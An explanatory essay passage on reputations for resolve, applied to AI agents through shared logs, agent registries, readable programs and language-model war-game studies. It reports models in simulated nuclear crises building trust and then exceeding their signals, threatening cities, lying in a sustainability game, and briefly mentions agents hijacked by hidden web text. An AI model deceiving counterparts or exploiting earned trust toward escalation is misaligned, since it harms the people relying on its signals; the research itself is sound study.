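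The earlier model shows how much war-weariness would cancel the benefit of fighting. With full transfer, observers think a defender will stand firm next time with probability 0.70 after a stand and 0.35 after a retreat, so weariness would have to halve the 0.70 to make fighting no better than retreating. With a transfer of one half, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.45, and a reduction of just over a quarter is enough. Lessons about resolve may apply only to similar disputes, but a public tired of war may be unwilling to fight anywhere. If the critics are right that transfer is low, fighting for reputation is therefore more likely to backfire.

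The most recent case is the war with Iran that the United States and Israel began with airstrikes in early 2026. President Trump had earlier promised to support Iranian protesters and then done nothing. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) quotes Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser, as thinking that the unkept promise was on his mind when he attacked. This is an informed guess, since she served in his first term. She expected the attack to strengthen deterrence because nobody would doubt American threats afterward. The article notes that many Americans already opposed the war by late March, and on Schwartz's theory their opposition could make the United States look less resolute than before.

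### A cult, or a sensible belief?

In a 2005 article, Shiping Tang argued that governments follow a "cult of reputation." In his view, reputations for resolve can't form because no authority above states protects a government that misjudges its rivals. A careful government therefore has to prepare for an adversary to fight, whatever that adversary did last time. If Tang is right, leaders who fight to build a reputation for resolve are trying to create a belief that other governments can't safely hold.

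Defenders of reputation reply that critics have to explain why so many experienced leaders believe something false. Leaders who misjudge their rivals can lose wars or their jobs, so it would be odd for nearly all of them to make the same mistake for centuries.

But this reply assumes that leaders can discover the mistake, and they often can't. A government that fights for its reputation never finds out what would have happened if it had backed down. If nobody challenges it afterward, its leaders can credit the war, and if somebody does, they can say they should have fought harder.

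Research on Southern honor suggests another way a belief can outlast its usefulness. A readiness to fight over insults makes sense for herders whose animals are easy to steal and who live far from any police. Their descendants kept the habit long after they had courts and sheriffs to protect them. The comparison is imperfect because governments still have no higher authority to protect them. But leaders may also bring a concern for reputation from domestic politics, where the same rivals watch each other for years and a politician who gives in to one can expect the others to hear about it.

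## How would shared logs and readable code change reputations between AI agents?

Someone bargaining with an AI agent can sometimes repeat almost the same negotiation, which a government can't do with a crisis. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that takes actions for a user, such as buying goods or negotiating a price. The company that makes it can run thousands of copies at once, record what they do, and let others read their instructions. A buyer who wins a concession from one copy can make the same demand of another a minute later.

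Most claims about how shared logs and readable code would change reputations between AI agents rest on game theory or analogy. The empirical evidence comes mainly from experiments with language models in simulated crises and from a public registry of agents that opened in January 2026.

### Copies of one policy

An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps situations to its actions, as fixed by its model, instructions and tools. In the transfer model, copies that run the same policy have the same type, so *r* between them should be close to 1. If one copy backs down, the forecast for every copy falls from 0.54 to 0.35, and the evenly balanced challenger then challenges them all.

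The effect could be larger than that. In the model, even an irresolute defender stands firm in 30 percent of disputes. But if one copy of an agent backs down and another faces the same demand in the same words, the challenger has already seen the response and doesn't need to guess whether the defender is resolute. If the agent always responds the same way to the same input, the chance that the second copy stands firm is zero.

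Many agents choose partly at random, so a challenger can improve its chances by trying repeatedly. If a sales agent refuses an unauthorized discount 98 percent of the time, a buyer who opens fifty separate conversations has a 64 percent chance of getting the discount at least once. A government with the same record in its disputes would have a formidable reputation, but no challenger could provoke it fifty times in quick succession.

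Copying therefore raises *n*, the number of extra challenges that a retreat brings. Suppose refusing a demand does 28 units of damage and each later concession would lose 1. A government with twenty commitments should concede, but a company with 1,000 copies exposed to the same demand should refuse. Unlike a government, the company can also concede today and rewrite the agent's instructions tonight, so that only the challenges arriving before the change count toward *n*.

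Copies of one model don't always run one policy, however. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that instances of the same system (an instance is roughly one conversation with a user) can behave differently because users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. If one landlord tells an agent never to cut the rent by more than 5 percent and another tells a copy to fill the apartment by Friday, a concession by the second copy is poor evidence about the first. A tenant usually can't see either instruction. The claim that *r* is close to 1 is an inference from shared code, and it holds only when the instructions, tools and circumstances match too.

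### Whose reputation is it?

Renshon and colleagues argued that observers attach a reputation to whoever has the most influence over the decision. Several parties influence an AI agent. Chan and Kolt's team suggest that a record of incidents could belong to an instance, a user, one version of a system or all its versions. The right choice depends on why the agent backed down:

| Why the agent backed down | Where to expect another retreat |
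|---|---|
| Someone tricked it with text hidden on a web page | In other copies that read similar text |
| Its user told it to close a deal by Friday | In that user's other urgent deals, whatever model the user runs |
| Training made the model too eager to agree | In every copy of that version, whoever uses it |
| The developer trains all its models that way | In later versions as well |

When a deal collapses, the user bears the losses, not the agent. The agent's record is mostly evidence about the user when the user sets firm limits, but it is stronger evidence about the model when the user leaves the bargaining to the agent.

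Observers can't tell from a single retreat which of these causes led to it, but with AI agents they can make comparisons that historians can't. They can watch one model work for many users, and one user switch between models. If retreats depend on the model rather than the user, the reputation should attach to the model.

### One act in a long record

When an AI agent backs down, the agent it yielded to may be the only other one that knows. A shared log lets everyone who later deals with the agent that backed down learn of it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that after a country backed down, the risk of a challenge rose less from uninvolved countries than from the country that had won. If uninvolved countries react less because they notice less, a shared log should narrow that gap among AI agents.

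Each act also matters less when an agent has a long log. If an agent has stood firm in 54 of 100 encounters and then backs down once, its rate of standing firm falls from 54.0 to 53.5 percent. In the two-type model, one retreat by a defender with no record lowered the forecast from 54 to 35 percent. The agent's rate changes less because it is based on a hundred observations, while the forecast for the newcomer was a guess.

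An observer can also learn more by separating large demands from small ones than by averaging across all of them. For example, an agent might have stood firm against all 50 large demands but only 4 of the 50 small ones. Observers would then learn almost nothing from another retreat over a small demand, but a retreat over a large one would be the first in 51 and would deserve attention. With enough entries, observers can measure how far conduct in one kind of dispute carries over to another, which Schelling and his critics had to make assumptions about. Most countries face international crises too rarely for observers to measure this from their records.

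Updates limit how far back the log is useful. If the developer replaced the model last night, today's retreat is the new model's only recorded act, and the 100 acts before it belong to the old model. Chan and Kolt's team therefore proposes that a system's identifier should change whenever its underlying model does, and that a retrained version should carry a link to the original. This depends on developers keeping the information current. The team notes that by April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

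An owner who controls the log can also edit it. If the owner of the agent above deletes 40 of its 46 retreats, the log shows 54 stands in 60 encounters, or 90 percent, which is the rate of a resolute defender.

### Discarding a bad name

An agent that can come back under a new name doesn't need to delete log entries. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem among people on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to every name, and in each round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

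If names are permanent, everyone can keep cooperating by punishing a cheater in the next round. The cheater gains 1 point immediately, but in the next round it has to cooperate while its partner defects, so it loses 1 point instead of earning 1. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average to a player with at least an even chance of still being in the game. But if players can take new names at will, the cheater returns as a newcomer and loses nothing.

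Friedman and Resnick proved that if a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no arrangement does much better than one in which newcomers accept bad treatment until they have earned trust. Even honest newcomers have to accept it, because some newcomers might be cheaters.

Their game is about cooperation, but the argument also applies to resolve. A defender that retreats and then takes a new name raises the forecast that it will stand firm from 0.35 back to 0.54. Challengers who know that defenders do this should trust every new name less. Once more than about a fifth of new names belong to defenders that have retreated before, the forecast for a newcomer falls below 0.5, and the evenly balanced challenger attacks every newcomer. Weak agents then gain less from changing names, but resolute agents with no record are attacked too.

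An entry fee would make new names less attractive but would also keep out people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick preferred a certificate that gives each person one permanent identifier in each setting, such as a group of support forums, without revealing who the person is. Such a certificate is harder to design for AI agents, since one person can run any number of them.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose tying agents to a legal person or company, as a license plate ties a car to its owner. An intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it only when necessary. They acknowledge that this would still reduce anonymity, which protects whistleblowers among others, and that thieves could steal the identity information.

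### What identifiers and registries record

By late 2026, these ideas ranged from proposals to working systems. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes giving each instance an identifier that links to its documentation, its past incidents, and any instances it created or was created by. The 2025 proposal adds certificates, in which an auditor or another party makes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that treats the program itself as the identity and uses cryptography to prove who operates it and which code ran.

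ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Its design includes separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work.

| System | Status | What it records | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance identifiers | Proposed 2024 | Which instance acted, and linked information about it | Whether the linked information is accurate |
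| Identity binding | Proposed 2025 | The person or company behind an agent | What the agent will do |
| Certificates | Proposed 2025 | An auditor's or owner's claims about an agent | Whether anyone checked them properly |
| *Binding Agent ID* | Prototype 2025 | Operator and program code | How that code will respond to a new demand |
| ERC-8004 identity registry | In use since January 2026 | Owner, and the address of a file describing the agent | Whether the agent works, or still runs the same policy |
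| ERC-8004 reputation registry | In use since January 2026 | Ratings from almost anyone | Whether the reviewer ever dealt with the agent |

Certificates have failed before. Chan and Wei's team give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. They cite evidence that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

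Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted*, examined every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and found more than 170,000 registered agents. Only 3 percent of agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had both a valid description file and at least one listed service. The registry for independent checks wasn't yet running on any of the three chains.

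The ratings were little better as evidence. The contract stops an agent's owner or operator from rating it, but the owner can open another account and use that instead. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Xiong and colleagues also traced where reviewers' accounts had first received money. On Base, 90.6 percent of reviewers belonged to groups funded from a common source, and removing their ratings left 86.8 percent of the rated agents with no ratings. A common source of funds doesn't prove a common owner, because a platform may fund accounts for unrelated people. But many of the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks like automation.

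The registry's plain average also fails to protect agents with long records. The most heavily rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, yet a single rating of about −155,000, which the contract would accept, would bring its score to zero. Even if the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, one perfect rating would lift the typical agent past 90, at a cost of between a quarter of a cent and six cents. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real transaction and using the median, which an attacker can control only by supplying about half of the ratings. There was still little incentive to cheat, since the median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace.

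A registered identity is also a transferable token, and its ratings are stored under the agent's number, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation and then run a different policy. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should tie together the operator, the software version, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behavior. Even that would mostly describe a reputation for reliable service. The common ERC-8004 labels cover qualities such as trust, quality and whether an agent responds, so a user would learn almost nothing from them about whether an agent carries out its threats.

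### Programs that read each other

Observers study an agent's past because they can't see how it will decide. If they could read and understand its policy, its past would add little. A challenger who can see that an agent will refuse a demand has no reason to care that it gave in to a different one last week.

Game theorists have studied an extreme version of this, in which programs read each other's code before acting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered a single round of the game Friedman and Resnick used, with each player submitting a program to choose for them. Normally each player should defect, since that earns more whatever the other does. But suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player earns 1 point. If one player switches to a different program,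 the texts no longer match, so the other program defects and the player who switched earns at most 0 points. Neither player therefore gains by switching. They cooperate without having met before or expecting to meet again, so reputation plays no part.

The program is fragile because an extra space in one copy makes both copies defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a less fragile approach in which programs simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs need a shared source of random numbers to reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

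Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. One of them defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate. When two copies meet, each can cooperate only after proving that the other will, which seems circular. Both cooperate if the length limit is large enough, though about 95 percent of the computer science students and faculty who heard the problem guessed that both would defect. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, if proving a statement would be enough to make it true, then a proof of it exists, and both programs find that proof.

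The opposite program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of it each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though the rule sounds friendlier. People may therefore predict the outcome wrongly even when they can read both policies in full.

These theorems are about short programs, and nobody can yet derive in this way what a large language model will do. Chan and Wei's team call meaningful guarantees about an AI system's general behavior an open research problem. For now, an observer who reads an agent's instructions needs the agent's record to know how closely it follows them.

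### Why commit first?

If others can read and trust an agent's policy, its owner could avoid fighting in one place just to make threats credible elsewhere. In the earlier island example, the defender could deter an attacker only because retreating would also damage its other commitments. Suppose an agent controls the defense, and the attacker can verify that it will fight and that nobody can change its instructions in time. The attacker will then stay away if he doesn't want a war, even if the agent's owner has backed down everywhere else.

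The difficult condition to meet is that nobody can change the agent's instructions. Once an attack begins, the owner would rather lose the island than fight for it, so it would like to switch the agent off. If the attacker thinks the owner can do that, he has to judge whether it will, perhaps by whether it has overridden its agents before. The owner's reputation then matters again, but as a reputation for leaving its agents alone rather than for fighting.

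If irreversible commitments were possible, they could create a race to commit first. Tennenholtz proved that readable programs can sustain any outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it could guarantee itself. If two agents are dividing 100 units and get nothing if they disagree, both an even split and a 90–10 split are possible, and the theorem doesn't determine which will happen.

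If two agents are dividing 100 and one irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 90 before the other commits to anything, the other must choose between 10 and nothing. Each user therefore has a reason to have their agent commit first, perhaps before learning how much the other side cares about the dispute. If both agents commit to 90 at the same time, both get nothing, and in a military dispute they might both be committed to war. This argument is theoretical, and researchers have not observed this behavior among deployed agents.

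An agent could instead have a policy of accepting an even split from anyone and refusing anything worse. It would do well against agents with the same policy but get nothing from one already committed to demanding 90. A user who cared only about that deal would want it to take the remaining 10. Refusing makes sense if other agents are watching and would otherwise demand 90 too, and that is the chain store's reason for fighting its first competitor.

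## How do language models treat reputation in simulated crises?

An AI agent that turns down a bad deal to impress other agents assumes they will learn from its refusal. Researchers have begun to test whether language models do, mostly by having models play games against each other. In the study that deals most directly with threats, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises.

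Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Every turn, both models assessed their opponent and predicted its next move. Then each chose a *signal*, which announced what it would do, and an *action*, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, which the models couldn't see.

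The side with the higher action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

Each model saw a list of its opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns. A second record kept nuclear-level actions that had gone far beyond the signal. Their weight fell by about 15 percent a turn, leaving a fifth after ten turns. Retreats appeared only in the five-turn list, so a model's failure to carry out a signaled nuclear strike was no longer on record six turns later, while a nuclear strike without warning still was.

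### What the models did

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Action went well beyond signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Action fell well short of signal | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Opponents' ratings that called its resolve "highly credible" | 46% | 51% | 26% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

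Payne counted an action as matching if it came within 50 points of the signal. Most conventional options are 10 points apart, while the nuclear ones are 50 to 150 apart. A model that signaled artillery exchanges and then began an all-out conventional war would therefore count as matching its signal.

In Payne's simulated crises, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but exceeded them 60 to 70 percent of the time at higher levels. Payne thinks Claude was building trust in order to exploit it later. He writes in *Shall we play a game*, from King's College London, that the models "actively cultivate reputations, then exploit them." Some of the contrast probably comes from the escalation scale, but not all of it. In one game, Claude signaled that it would move nuclear weapons forward and instead threatened to destroy its opponent's cities.

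The models also made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and usually followed through. Claude described GPT-5.2's threats as hollow, but opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of them, about as often as after Claude's (29 percent). The two models' records affected what opponents wrote about them much more than how often opponents gave way. But with only 34 threats from Claude, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how often opponents de-escalated.

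The 27 percent figure doesn't show that threats were useless either, because Payne doesn't compare it with how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. Fearon's argument about selection also applies, since a model probably threatens most when its opponent is already pressing hard.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, not even the mildest, a symbolic gesture of restraint. The closest any came was to send its forces back to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models reluctant to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the scoring gave them little reason to concede. A model lost territory when it chose a lower action than its opponent, and conceding couldn't bring about a settlement.

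### GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents' responses reflected this. Claude, for example, wrote that GPT-5.2 had bluffed about nuclear weapons twice and kept doing less than it announced, and Claude increased its pressure.

Payne's "resolve" rating can be confusing because it measures whether a state follows through on what it says, which is closer to a reputation for honesty. GPT-5.2 could therefore receive the best rating for resolve while its opponents thought it safe to attack. In Sartori's theory, conceding openly protects the credibility of later threats, but GPT-5.2 gave ground while constantly issuing threats.

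The model's losses are weaker evidence about reputation than they seem, because under the scoring rules a model that kept choosing lower actions would have lost territory even to an opponent that ignored its record. The opponents' explanations of their decisions are better evidence, since they refer to that record.

The models also cited an opponent's reputation when it misled them. Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of a crisis due to end on turn 12, and it treated an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing the mismatch between what GPT-5.2 said and what it did. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

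Payne says GPT-5.2 "weaponized this reputation," though he allows that it may not have done so on purpose. There is little evidence of a deliberate trap in the second game. GPT-5.2's signal that turn announced exactly the strikes it chose, but by Payne's description of the procedure, opponents saw a signal only on the following turn. GPT-5.2 gave the approaching deadline and its territorial losses as its reasons and didn't mention that Gemini would be off guard.

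Press's theory would have served GPT-5.2's opponents better than their reading of its record. GPT-5.2 was about to lose and had almost no turns left to recover, so its present interests favored a desperate move. It had shown restraint earlier, when it still had time to improve its position. That restraint poorly predicted its later behavior, even within the same game, against the same opponent and over the same territory, because the deadline had changed what restraint would lead to.

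### What the scenarios told the models

Payne writes that the models invoked credibility and reputation "spontaneously", but four of his seven scenarios included warnings that weakness would have effects elsewhere. In one, three allies were watching, and appearing weak would set off "a cascade of defections." Another included a warning about a cascade of territorial losses. The other two included the warning, addressed to the declining power, that "backing down triggers a cascade of challenges globally." In a game based on one of these two, Claude, playing the declining power, justified a massive escalation by writing that accepting its losses would "trigger cascade effects globally."

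The instructions therefore contained part of the domino theory. Payne also asked the models to rate their opponent's credibility every turn, and his profile of one leader listed credibility among that leader's main concerns. The study shows that models can reason fluently from the domino theory, but it can't show that they would adopt it on their own.

The warnings didn't determine how the models behaved. GPT-5.2 received the same warnings, but when it played a copy of itself in the scenario with the watching allies, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one side was slowly losing territory.

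All three scenarios without deadlines contained a warning about cascades, but only one of the four with deadlines did. Two of the deadline scenarios also encouraged extreme action, one with the claim that whoever struck first would probably survive and the other with the phrase "all options must be considered." Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. He could do so by running the same crisis with and without a deadline, and with and without the cascade warning.

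The games between copies of one model have a similar problem. Payne concludes that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, based on a game in which two copies of Claude believed each other's threats and finished in 7 turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and finished in 9. Each pairing played only one game, and the Claude and GPT-5.2 games used different scenarios, so any of the differences could come from the model, the scenario or luck.

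### When accidents look like character

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponent when an escalation was unintended, but none of them did. Opponents treated the accidents as evidence of aggression or unreliability, which Payne calls the fundamental attribution error.

It may be too harsh to criticize an observer for blaming an opponent's character, rather than an accident, when the opponent goes far beyond its signal. Accidents affected at most about 15 percent of nuclear-level actions, while Claude exceeded its signals in well over half of its actions at those levels, so blaming character would usually have been right. Blaming character also fits Mercer's prediction that observers attribute an adversary's unwelcome conduct to its character. The simulation had no allies, so it couldn't test his prediction about them.

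### Would other scenarios give the same picture?

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) found much less talk of confrontation. The study gave six models, including GPT-5.2, the same briefings and options that American students had used in four training exercises, on topics such as Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models mostly justified their choices by stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and reasoned little about how to beat an adversary. Like the students, they still chose more severe options in the second round.

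These models weren't competing for a score and had no record of an opponent's behavior. The contrast suggests that models talk about reputation when the task makes it important, but it doesn't show which setting better predicts what they would do as advisers in a real crisis.

The language and format of the prompts may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English and asks whether other languages might strengthen restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research on how prompt formatting affects models' answers and how unreliable models are at multiple-choice questions. Payne's models similarly chose from a long list of options every turn.

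All three companies have since released newer models, and a reputation that GPT-5.2 earned in these games may say little about its successors.

### Games with no past, and games with a record

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested a simpler game in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, but peace is better for both than mutual attack. He ran 80 games of each version with four models.

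| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% |

The models' behavior changed a lot when they knew when the simulation would end, as game theory predicts. In Tingley and Walter's chain-store game, students hardly changed their behavior when the game was twice as long. The comparison is loose, since the students always knew how long their game would last, but it suggests that deadlines could affect models more than they affect people.

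Wars were less common when agents could send messages, but the messages themselves can't explain most of the drop. Agents could read a message only in the next period, and nearly all the wars in that version began in the first period. Being told that they could communicate seems to have made the models less likely to attack before they had read any messages. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that cheap talk can keep the peace. A reputation for honesty couldn't have played much part either, because an agent that promised peace and then attacked ended the game, and nothing carried over to the next one.

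*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a sustainability game that, in some versions, shows agents a record of their neighbors' honesty. Each agent builds up industry and military forces, can attack its neighbors to take their industry, and draws on a shared natural environment. If the environment runs out, everyone loses. Agents can declare whom they will attack next, and the record shows how well their neighbors' past declarations matched their actions.

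Agents made false declarations even without permission to lie. Permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion, and direct betrayal rose little. Declarations made agents less likely to be wiped out but did not stop the fighting. The environment also lasted longer when agents could see records of past honesty and the current state of the environment.

That is some evidence that a record of honesty can change how a group of models behaves. It doesn't test Sartori's central claim, which would require comparing how opponents respond to the same threat from an agent with a good record and from a known liar. The results may also depend partly on a false belief, because the researchers deliberately told the agents that green energy restores the environment, when in the game it only slows the damage.

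### Setting the record by experiment

The closest counterpart to the human experiments on past conduct comes from Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*. They used the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperate-or-defect game that Friedman and Resnick studied. To test whether models use others' reputations, the researchers have a model play a single round with a stranger. The model sees a short history and the stranger's public score, which the researchers set to high, medium or low. To test whether models look after their own reputations, they tell the model either that future opponents will see its choice or that the choice is anonymous.

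Across all the tests, Jung and colleagues found that models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. Models trained to reason at length tended to favor immediate points, though a short reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several of them more likely to return cooperation. All were small models that anyone can download, and larger ones may behave differently.

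In *CoopEval* (2026), models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history yet. This may be because the models met partners without a history mostly at the start, when they may have been readier to cooperate with anyone. Giving the models more detailed histories slightly reduced cooperation.

Models may also be poor judges of other agents' records. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) found that models tend to be too forgiving when deciding who deserves a good reputation, so they can fail to stop exploitation over time. A registry that used such models to rate agents could leave cheaters in good standing.

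These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to control agents by threatening their reputations. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that the usual theory assumes a seller who responds rationally to incentives. A language model may respond more to the wording of its prompt than to incentives, so a penalty large enough to deter a rational seller from cheating might not change its behavior. Deterrence theory makes a similar assumption about challengers.

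### What nobody has tested on models yet

None of these experiments varies at random whether an opponent backed down in an earlier dispute while keeping its forces and stakes the same. Several other findings about people have no close counterpart either:

| Finding about people or states | Closest experiment with models | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| People think a country less resolute after it backs down, even when they know its forces and stakes | Jung and colleagues' strangers with high or low scores | A record of retreats, since the scores concern cooperation |
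| Countries that yield face more challenges, including from uninvolved countries | Payne's crises | A third party that watches and can start a new dispute |
| A change of leader removes part of the effect of past conduct | None | An opponent whose model changes while its country's record stays |
| Statistics cannot yet show whether a caught bluff does more harm than an open concession | Bhandary and colleagues' record of declarations | Concessions with and without an earlier threat |
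| Afghan withdrawal: Americans expected more damage to their reputation than foreigners reported | None | A comparison of what one model expects others to infer with what they do infer |

Chupilkin lists alliance commitments and audience costs among the subjects that similar games could cover, and Payne proposes crises with several countries.

Payne has published his code, so the missing experiment on retreats would be fairly simple. A researcher could randomly show a model one of two five-turn records, identical in territory, forces and time remaining, in which the same opponent either stood firm or backed down. The model's forecast would show whether the record affected its judgment of the opponent's resolve, and its action would show whether that judgment changed what it did.

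Running that test thousands of times would produce a precise estimate for one model and one set of instructions. This would be more like questioning one leader thousands of times than thousands of leaders once, so researchers would need to repeat the test with many models and differently worded crises.
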